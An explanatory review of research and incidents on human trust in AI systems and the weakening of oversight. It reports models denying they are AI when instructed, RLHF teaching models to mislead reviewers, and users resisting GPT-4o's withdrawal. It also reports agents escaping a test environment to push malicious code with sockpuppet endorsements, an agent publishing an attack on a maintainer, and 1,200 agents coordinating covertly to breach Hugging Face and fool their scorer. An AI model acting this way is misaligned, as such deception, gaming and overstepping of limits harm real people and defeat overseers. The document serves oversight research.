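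After the week, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI system, and 20 of the 22 participants guessed correctly which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight. Participants may also have noticed something odd during the week but not cared enough to pursue it. If so, simply warning them that some partners might be machines could have changed the result substantially.

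### Asking a model whether it is a machine

The suspicious participants did the obvious thing and asked. The agent denied being an AI system, because its instructions told it to.

Gressel and colleagues tested how firmly models follow such an instruction. They gave the agent's instructions to models from three companies, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, and asked each model five questions, 20 times each. Some questions were plain, such as whether it was a bot. Others added that such deception is unethical, or that the user wasn't comfortable talking to a disguised AI. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

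This shows that a customer of these companies could switch off disclosure with a sentence or two of instructions, although the companies had trained their models to be open about being AI. It doesn't show that the models lie about their nature without such instructions. All three models are now old, and a company could train a newer one to refuse. Until users can rely on that, they can't conclude from a "no" to "Are you a bot?" that they are talking to a person, though a "yes" is still informative.

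Automatic filters did no better. The researchers generated 250 fictional week-long conversations from the early stages of a romance scam and ran them through three commercial tools that look for harmful content. The tools caught none of them for the right reason. One tool, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged nearly all of a set of tax scams, which contain threats and demands. A romance scam contains compliments and questions about someone's day until quite late on, so a filter that reads one message at a time has nothing to flag, and most people would see nothing wrong either.

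### Four weeks with a warmer or colder machine

People who use a chatbot for a month usually know that it is an AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,028 British adults who talked with an AI system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The study had no human partners. The researchers varied how hard the system tried to form a relationship.

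Kirk and colleagues did this by modifying Meta's LLM Llama-3.1-70B. An LLM represents text internally as long lists of numbers. They trained an extra list, called a steering vector, that made the model warmer when added and colder when subtracted. The warm versions joked, spoke of their own feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and behaved like tools. Users rarely managed to change a steered model's manner by asking, whereas a model that had only been instructed to be warm or cold often changed when asked.

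Each participant got one of five settings, from coldest to warmest. Half discussed their feelings and personal lives, and the other half discussed British policy. Half of all participants had a system that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

On scales from 0 to 100, the warm versions differed from the cold ones as follows:

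| What participants reported | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the system and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the system, for instance by acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the system as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

Confiding in a system and acting on its advice are the measures closest to trust, because both make a person vulnerable. Warmth raised these measures least, and had a much larger effect on people's feelings. The topic of conversation affected them more. People who discussed their personal lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance and 6.7 points higher on sharing than those who discussed policy, and both gaps grew over the month. Comfort in sharing was fairly high in every group, averaging 68, so most participants seem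 to have been willing to confide in a machine whether or not it acted like a friend.

The moderately warm version generally produced the most attachment, and people liked the warmest one less. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. They also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be warmer. A typical 2025 model fell between the unmodified Llama and the moderately warm version in warmth.

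In the first conversation, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. This matters for the argument that training on human ratings will steadily improve machines' social skills. Developers mostly collect ratings of single conversations, so they may be training models to make a good first impression that does not last.

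Sadness at parting nevertheless increased over the month, especially in the final week, when participants were about to lose the system. At the end, Kirk and colleagues told people that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye. Forty-four percent did, although it took time and earned them no extra money. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

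For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a warning sign of dependence. They counted even slight changes, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The comparison between groups is more informative. They estimated that for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm version instead of policy with a cold one, one more person would show this pattern.

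After four weeks, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or on loneliness and social ties. They improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, but that benefit shrank too. People who talked about their feelings for a month ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy.

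Memory made little difference, although the scheduling agent's perfect records had seemed to be one of its main advantages. Kirk's participants clearly noticed when a system remembered them, but being remembered did not make them find it more likeable or engaging, and most of memory's other effects were small or absent. People even found warm versions without memory more personal than cold versions. However, these systems had no tasks to do for the user between conversations. Remembering a promise and keeping it, as the scheduling agent could, might matter more than remembering a personal detail, such as a dog's name.

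Making the model warmer also made it less honest. The steered model's score on tests of telling users what they want to hear rose from 37% at a very cold setting to 89% at a very warm one. Both settings were more extreme than any in the trial. If the pattern holds at milder settings, making a system friendlier makes people feel closer to it but also makes it less trustworthy.

### Replika against word games

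Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, studied how a companion chatbot affects people's relationships with each other. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play the *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The games are a sensible comparison because they also involve typing alone on a phone. The 155 people who finished did their task more than six days a week on average.

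The two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or how they thought the task had affected their friends and family. The Replika group had a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Kirk and colleagues also found no lasting benefit or harm on average.

The two studies agree less on attachment. Kirk's participants said that they felt sad and that they might seek AI companionship in future. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants four weeks after the trial whether they had carried on without being paid, and most of those who answered in the chatbot group had not. Of these 65 people, 14 said they were still chatting with Replika or had done so since the trial, while 40 of the 65 who answered in the other group had kept playing the word games.

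That doesn't rule out strong attachment among people who seek out a companion app, because researchers assigned these participants to Replika and many may never have wanted one. Participants who wanted company more at the start did attribute more human qualities to the chatbot, and those who attributed more human qualities to it also reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly good ones. Being lonely at the start made no difference. Some participants in the other group attributed human qualities to the word games, which supports Schneier's remark that people will treat almost anything as a person.

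Guingrich and Graziano also summarise earlier trials, which had varied results. In a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people had seven short conversations with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, over three weeks. They liked it less and confided in it less over time. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), people who chatted socially with modern systems such as ChatGPT became more attached to them, but not more dependent. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who spent longer talking to it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The differences were small, and may have arisen because lonely people talk to ChatGPT more.

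### What changes with longer contact

Where AI systems did better than people, Hackenburg's systems supplied more facts in each conversation, and Gressel's agent seems to have offered more attention. One person typing alone can't easily match this, but a well-organised team might, and the experiments didn't test one. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't let their human persuaders paste in text, but a real campaign could give its canvassers a library of well-researched paragraphs. Scam gangs already give their workers scripts and sometimes assign several workers to one victim.

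They also leave a gap between the short studies and the long ones. Participants in the experiments with human competitors did not know they were talking to a machine, like people who meet a covert AI account in an online forum. Kirk's participants knew, but they had no human partner to compare it with. Neither design matches Ruth's situation, because she knows the agent is software and will work with it for years. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, which suggests that knowing the agent is software may not protect her much from a single argument. It is still unknown whether a machine that people know to be a machine can earn more trust than a competent human colleague over several months.

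Machines do not clearly gain an advantage over time. The effect of one persuasive conversation had mostly gone after ten months, though a system that talks to someone every day could keep renewing it. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test this. Kirk's results suggest that charm, at least, would wear off with daily use. But people found warm and cold versions of the system equally helpful, and they grew to like the cold ones. If Ruth comes to depend on the scheduling agent, it may well be dull and useful, and she would have no particular reason to be suspicious of it.

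## Studies of the people who are supposed to keep watch

Ruth's job is to notice when the scheduling agent's records are wrong. Researchers can measure how well people do this kind of job by planting errors in a system's output and counting how many the reviewer misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. The finding about favourable views is fairly direct evidence that trusting AI makes people check less, although experimenters can't assign opinions at random, and people who like AI may be less careful in general.

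### Wrong advice to doctors

Most of the experiments on professionals involve doctors. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the product some credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

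| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The opening run of ten resembles, on a small scale, earning trust before exploiting it, but all 27 radiologists saw it, so nobody can tell how much it contributed. The gap between the columns also combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. Bad suggestions certainly do cause harm, though. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without advice.

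A colleague's bad advice might do just as much damage. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. So these studies don't show that doctors trust a machine more than they would a human colleague. But software can give a second opinion on every scan, while a colleague gives one only occasionally.

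Doctors also make the opposite mistake. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. The doctors evidently ignored some good advice or failed to get it from the model. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with an AI system did better than doctors without one, but not clearly better than the system alone. This is a problem for oversight, because a hospital manager who looks only at average accuracy will conclude that the doctor adds nothing, even though she is there for the rare case in which the system goes badly wrong.

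### Doctors who checked the sources

Having a system cite its sources is an obvious way to make its answers easier to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors answered 16 questions each. For each question, they gave their own answer and then saw CORA's answer and sources. They had to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

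The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so a little of the gain may come from the second look itself.

| Situation | Doctor thought a source supported CORA | Doctor saw no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
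| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 | 23 of 25 |

These doctors trusted CORA but still checked. When they saw no support for a wrong answer, they almost always rejected it, but in 15 cases checking seems to have led them to give up the right answer. The numbers are small, and the cause could run the other way, since a doctor already half persuaded may read a source generously. Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge the sources separately from the answer, but people can't always do that.

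The doctors also had reason to care about sources. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated them found a supporting source, and on 66% of the rest. Sensible reviewers come to rely on a check that usually works. If Ruth asks the scheduling agent for the log behind a disputed visit and the log looks fine, she will close the complaint, and most of the time she will be right.

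### Training a model on approval

Training LLMs on people's preferences might make the models' errors harder to spot, which would make doctors' mistakes more worrying. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model then scores the LLM's answers during training. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, the reward model won't learn to either, and it will give both similar scores.

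The best-known test of this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which applied RLHF to two small models. One answered questions about a long passage, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

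| Task and source of the reward | All judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; human ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; general preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

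After RLHF, reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were barely more correct. In the first row, the reviewers did worse than chance after RLHF. They used the full three minutes both before and after, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained model invented statistics and quoted the passage selectively. Its programs became harder to read, but wrong ones passed the few tests reviewers thought to write.

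In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not see the passage. Under these conditions a model learns to be persuasive because it can hardly learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human reviewers.

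*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original team's reply that many companies also cut long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates reviewers who have no time to read it. The first point is a weak defence of a study that claimed to test standard practice. The second is better, because many real reviewers lack the time or the records to check what they approve. The study still shows that reviewers who had the passage accepted far more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right, and a developer could produce such a model by rewarding answers that nobody has properly checked. How often ordinary training produces such models is unknown, and Chandna and colleagues themselves consider the risk plausible for future models.

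### Asking the system whether it is sure

A reviewer who doubts an LLM's analysis may question the LLM about it. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged an LLM's analysis, it responded with more arguments, more claims to credibility and more emotional appeals instead of reconsidering. MIT Sloan reports that the model was GPT-4 and quotes Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, as saying that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised."

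That goes too far. A model should keep its answer when it is right, and one that keeps a wrong answer does harm only if the consultant accepts it and has no other way to check. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer model might change its answer too readily when challenged, which would be no more informative. Still, the study is a good reason for Ruth not to treat the agent's answer to "Are you sure?" as a check, and she would learn more by phoning the client.

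### Remedies

One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the system's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But the doctors in Chanda's study all committed to an answer first, and many still gave up right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

*Trusting the Tool* cites some studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the output was easy compared with doing the task from scratch. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased advice. Ruth can check the explanation "the client was in hospital on Tuesday" with one phone call, but she has no easy way to check "no better rota was possible".

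A more ambitious remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that an equally skilled opponent can point out falsehoods that the judge can't spot alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 to compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system advises the judge. Debate raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Most organisations today give their reviewers something closer to consultancy. The same study found that LLMs playing the part of human judges reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, against 70.1% for actual human judges, which will tempt organisations to replace the human judge too.

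*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a larger gain in judges' accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%. After hearing both sides, the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so it provides no evidence of a carry-over.

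Debate may also work least well when people need it most. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025) with four kinds of oversight game. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method did worse as the system grew stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how hard it is to help judges who can already see the output of a system that is usually right. Ruth is in that position every day, since the agent's explanations have nearly always been true.

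### A week of conversations with Claude

Records of ordinary use show how people behave without the set task, time limit and marking of an experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of risk in conversations with Claude. A user might come away with false beliefs, for instance because Claude confirms that her colleagues are conspiring against her. She might hand over her moral judgements ("I only trust your ethical guidance"). Or she might hand over decisions and actions that ought to reflect her own values, such as what to write to her husband. The researchers call this the "potential" for disempowerment because they could rarely tell from a transcript what the user really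 values or does next. Giving up some control can also help people, as it usually does when a patient relies on a good doctor.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. In some conversations, users asked for complete messages to a romantic interest, sent them as written and came straight back for the next one. Some regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me".

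In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief. They consider this a lower bound, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. Most users who had acted on such beliefs still held them.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. This suggests that training a model to please its users could make the problem worse, though people may also have a lasting wish to be told what to do. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed.

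Anthropic was studying its own product, and outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because the conversations are private. It also used its own models as raters. Claude Opus 4.5 rated conversations that were mostly with other Claude models, and it could easily share their blind spots. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale. That is a lenient test, because a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. The classifier also made some clear errors. When looking for users who submitted to Claude's authority, it included users who had ordered Claude to call *them* "Master". Still, a company that only wanted good publicity would probably not have published the upward trend or the thumbs-up result.

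### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

If enough users depend on a system, they may resist when its owner tries to remove it. This happened in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and dropped an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal at under 24 hours. Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored* quotes Gizmodo, which counted 72 hours of revolt before chief executive Sam Altman announced the model's return on Sunday 10 August.

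OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model, users mourn loss of their romantic companion* reports grief among users, especially in China. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who had already started building their own versions, which was possible partly because OpenAI kept the model available to developers.

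By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This understates its appeal, since only paying users could choose it. ChatGPT also has over 800 million weekly users, so even that share can be several hundred thousand people.

The case shows that users can delay a system's withdrawal, here by six months, and that a small group can be enough if they are paying customers. This is the second of the four routes to weaker oversight, in which other people defend the system. Attachment may not have been the only cause of the delay, because some of the protesters wanted a familiar tool for their work. The case also doesn't show that GPT-4o was better than people or organisations at winning loyalty, since Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe in 1985 after less than three months of protest.

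We also can't learn much from this episode about how a company would handle a dangerous system. OpenAI was replacing an old product with one it considered better, so it lost little by giving in. If it had found that GPT-4o was stealing from users, it would have had a much stronger reason to hold firm, and many of the protesters might have changed sides. The harder case is one in which the company has evidence of danger that users don't believe. Nobody outside OpenAI could have determined whether GPT-4o was dangerous by testing how much its users loved it.

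### What people say about their trust

Surveys that compare people's trust in AI with their trust in governments, companies or each other are hard to interpret. Someone who says she trusts a chatbot more than her government may be thinking of recipes when she rates the chatbot and taxes when she rates the government. One respondent may also take "AI" to mean a chatbot, while another takes it to mean a camera that recognises faces.

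Stated trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than people and then cooperated with them less. People misjudge their own understanding too. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which people given fluent help by an LLM felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. A manager who asks reviewers whether they understand what they are approving may therefore get the most confident answers from the reviewers who understand it least.

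People's opinions of AI do tell us something about how they oversee it. In the annotation experiment, people who liked AI corrected fewer errors. But how much effort a correction took also mattered, and a survey about trust would not show that.

### Which of these people were overseers

The doctors, consultants and paid reviewers are the most like Ruth. They had relevant skills and a reason to get the answer right, but they still let many mistakes through in the planted-error experiments. However, they judged one answer at a time. None had to notice patterns across thousands of cases or decide whether to switch the system off, and none had worked with it for years.

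Claude's users and GPT-4o's subscribers were members of the public, and nobody had asked them to supervise anything, so their behaviour can't show how a trained overseer would act. But it can affect an overseer's work, because developers may train the next model on users' ratings, and because she may have to explain to users why she wants to withdraw the current one.

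## Incidents in real communities

Most of the studies of reviewers and users were short, and nobody in them was trying to do lasting harm. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can spend years earning trust before abusing it, as someone did in the software project XZ Utils between 2021 and 2024. As far as anyone knows, the attacker was human, so the case gives a standard for judging what AI agents have done since.

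### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, included in most versions of the Linux operating system. It is open-source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes, and a maintainer decides which to accept. For years the maintainer was Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless change, followed by many useful ones. In the spring of 2022, posters using other unfamiliar names began to complain on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to somebody with more time. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gave Jia Tan increasing authority, and by March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases. Jia Tan's February 2024 release contained a hidden backdoor that would have let whoever planted it run commands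 on affected servers.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about a month later because logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should. The release had reached test versions of several Linux systems but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, who may have been a team. The complaints about Collin probably came from fake identities controlled by the same person or group, though nobody has proved it.

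Collin's trust in Jia Tan was reasonable given the evidence he had. He had seen more than a year of good work before he handed over the releases, and a friend's reference could not have added much. Jia Tan acted like a player in the trust game who returns a fair share for many rounds and then tries to keep everything.

Getting into one project also took more than two years of skilled work, which is presumably why such attacks are rare, or at least rarely discovered. An AI agent that could do the honest part of the work cheaply could try the same thing on a thousand projects at once.

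### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that supported Hackenburg's experiments, also tests how well AI agents can break into computers. In July 2026 it ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run.

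Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced part of the institute's technical paper, which describes what this agent did over 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for terms related to its task, found an open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge, and tried to get malicious code into it. It looked up the project's maintainers and proposed the code from an account on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. It also wrote to both maintainers under invented names.

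A suspicious member of the public tested the code on an isolated machine, to which the agent briefly gained access. A GitHub user warned that the proposal contained malware. The agent denied it and used a second account to say that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". According to a summary of the agent's reasoning, it planned to wait a few minutes before posting the endorsement so that the endorsement would look like independent feedback. The Record reports that the agent also rewrote the history of its code and called the malicious part an accident. The maintainer refused the code.

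Like whoever was behind Jia Tan, the agent used fake bystanders to put pressure on a maintainer. But Jia Tan had done months of useful work when the complaints began, while the agent's accounts were strangers to the project and had done nothing for it. This was a poor attempt by the standard of a human expert, although the agent was trying to finish a task and had no reason to spend two years on it.

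AISI learned of this from its own security staff, not from GitHub. On the morning of 28 July, they noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs.

AISI gives several reasons for caution. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests about hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. It could not establish when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, and the evidence it had analysed by August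 was mixed. It planned to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, review the incident, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope.

Willison was not at all surprised that agents with these settings attacked real targets. Schneier read the instructions, which AISI had published, and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models, like a genie, had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

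Schneier's point affects how much blame the models deserve more than how dangerous they are. Someone who hires a locksmith to test the office door doesn't normally have to tell him not to impersonate the neighbours. Ruth could not list everything her scheduling agent shouldn't do to 3,000 families, so she too relies on it to stay within unstated limits.

A more serious doubt is whether the agent believed the maintainers were real people. If it thought they were characters in a puzzle, lying to them was more like bluffing at cards. Even so, it worked out how to make one party look like two independent ones, without being told to deceive anyone. An agent that can do this in a game can do it elsewhere, though the incident doesn't show whether it would.

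### An agent that attacked a maintainer

The agent in AISI's test posed as several people. A few months earlier, another open-source project had trouble with an agent that did little to hide that it was an AI. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh describes what happened after he rejected the agent's code in February 2026. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an LLM act online for days with little supervision. Its profile was full of crabs, prawns and lobsters, which Willison noted are a common sign of OpenClaw.

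The agent had offered a small speed improvement. Shambaugh turned it down because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and because he had set the task aside for beginners. Writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change himself would have, and he saw no point in spending that effort on a program that would not stay and join the project. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. In passages quoted by 404 Media, it complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping.

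The attack did not get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. But Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the original discussion. His count is informal, he was the target of the attack, and some of those commenters may have just thought that projects should accept good code from anyone. It still suggests that an agent with no reputation can damage a person's reputation, at least among people who read only one side.

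It is unclear how much of this the agent did on its own. Its owner came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and then mostly sent it messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering or reading the attack. A file describing the agent's personality included the phrase "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down if it was right. The software lets an agent edit this file, and the owner did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

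Shambaugh and a reader reconstructed the account's activity and found that it had published the attack 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests that no human was typing. In a later post, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The last possibility had a precedent on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, where an early study that he cites attributed an estimated 54% of the activity to humans. 404 Media also warned that people were exaggerating what such agents could do.

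The news site Ars Technica covered the affair using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Within days the site admitted this, the reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 readers commented on the site's statement. Shambaugh took this as an example of reputation working, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had something to lose. MJ Rathbun also published an apology, but nobody could make its owner lose anything. The owner had used models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The owner kept the agent running for six days after the attack, and could have opened another account when the first went quiet.

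The agent was building a public record of contributions while its owner stayed hidden. If it had also hidden that it was software, reviewers would probably have spent longer considering its code. This gives future owners a motive to conceal that their agents are software.

### Covert accounts on Reddit

For several months from late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 LLM-written comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview and hid their origin. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes her mind awards the successful commenter a "delta". Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, sex and politics from her earlier posts.

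The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and neither the members nor the moderators had agreed to take part. The researchers told the moderators afterwards, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

Their draft summary claimed that the AI accounts won deltas three to six times as often as human commenters. The posters had invited arguments and did not know they were in an experiment, so the setting is closer to ordinary life than Hackenburg's conversations with paid participants. But no journal reviewed the result. The human figure covers everyone who comments on the forum, including people who put little effort into their replies, so the study compared the AI accounts with average people rather than experts.

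The accounts could also lie about personal experience, an advantage that an unscrupulous human would share. A comment about sexual violence carries more weight if the reader believes that it comes from a victim. The researchers said that they had checked each comment before posting it, so people were involved throughout.

According to the draft, no forum user had voiced a suspicion that an AI system was writing the comments. Reddit said that it had detected many of the accounts. Both statements can be true, because a company can check technical signs that readers never see. But the members learned about the fake commenters mainly because the people who ran them admitted it.

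### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The AI systems in the cases so far were trying to win people over, but the largest incident of 2026 involved hardly any persuasion of humans. It showed how much AI agents can rely on each other even when their overseers intend to keep them apart.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got into its private systems.

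Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They aimed to trick the program that would score them, and sought details of how it worked in Hugging Face's data. They already had a way to produce the right answers dishonestly, but they expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night by handing in their answers.

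The agents quickly developed something like an organisation:

- **Managers.** One agent sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Others accepted its assignments and passed parts of them on.
- **Permission.** Agents announced plans and let others veto them. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea.
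- **Sacrifice.** Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of time and sometimes put pressure on them.
- **Proof of identity.** After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing important messages with a code that others could check.

These checks did not always work well. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature shows only that a message came from the same agent as an earlier one, not that the agent is honest or competent.

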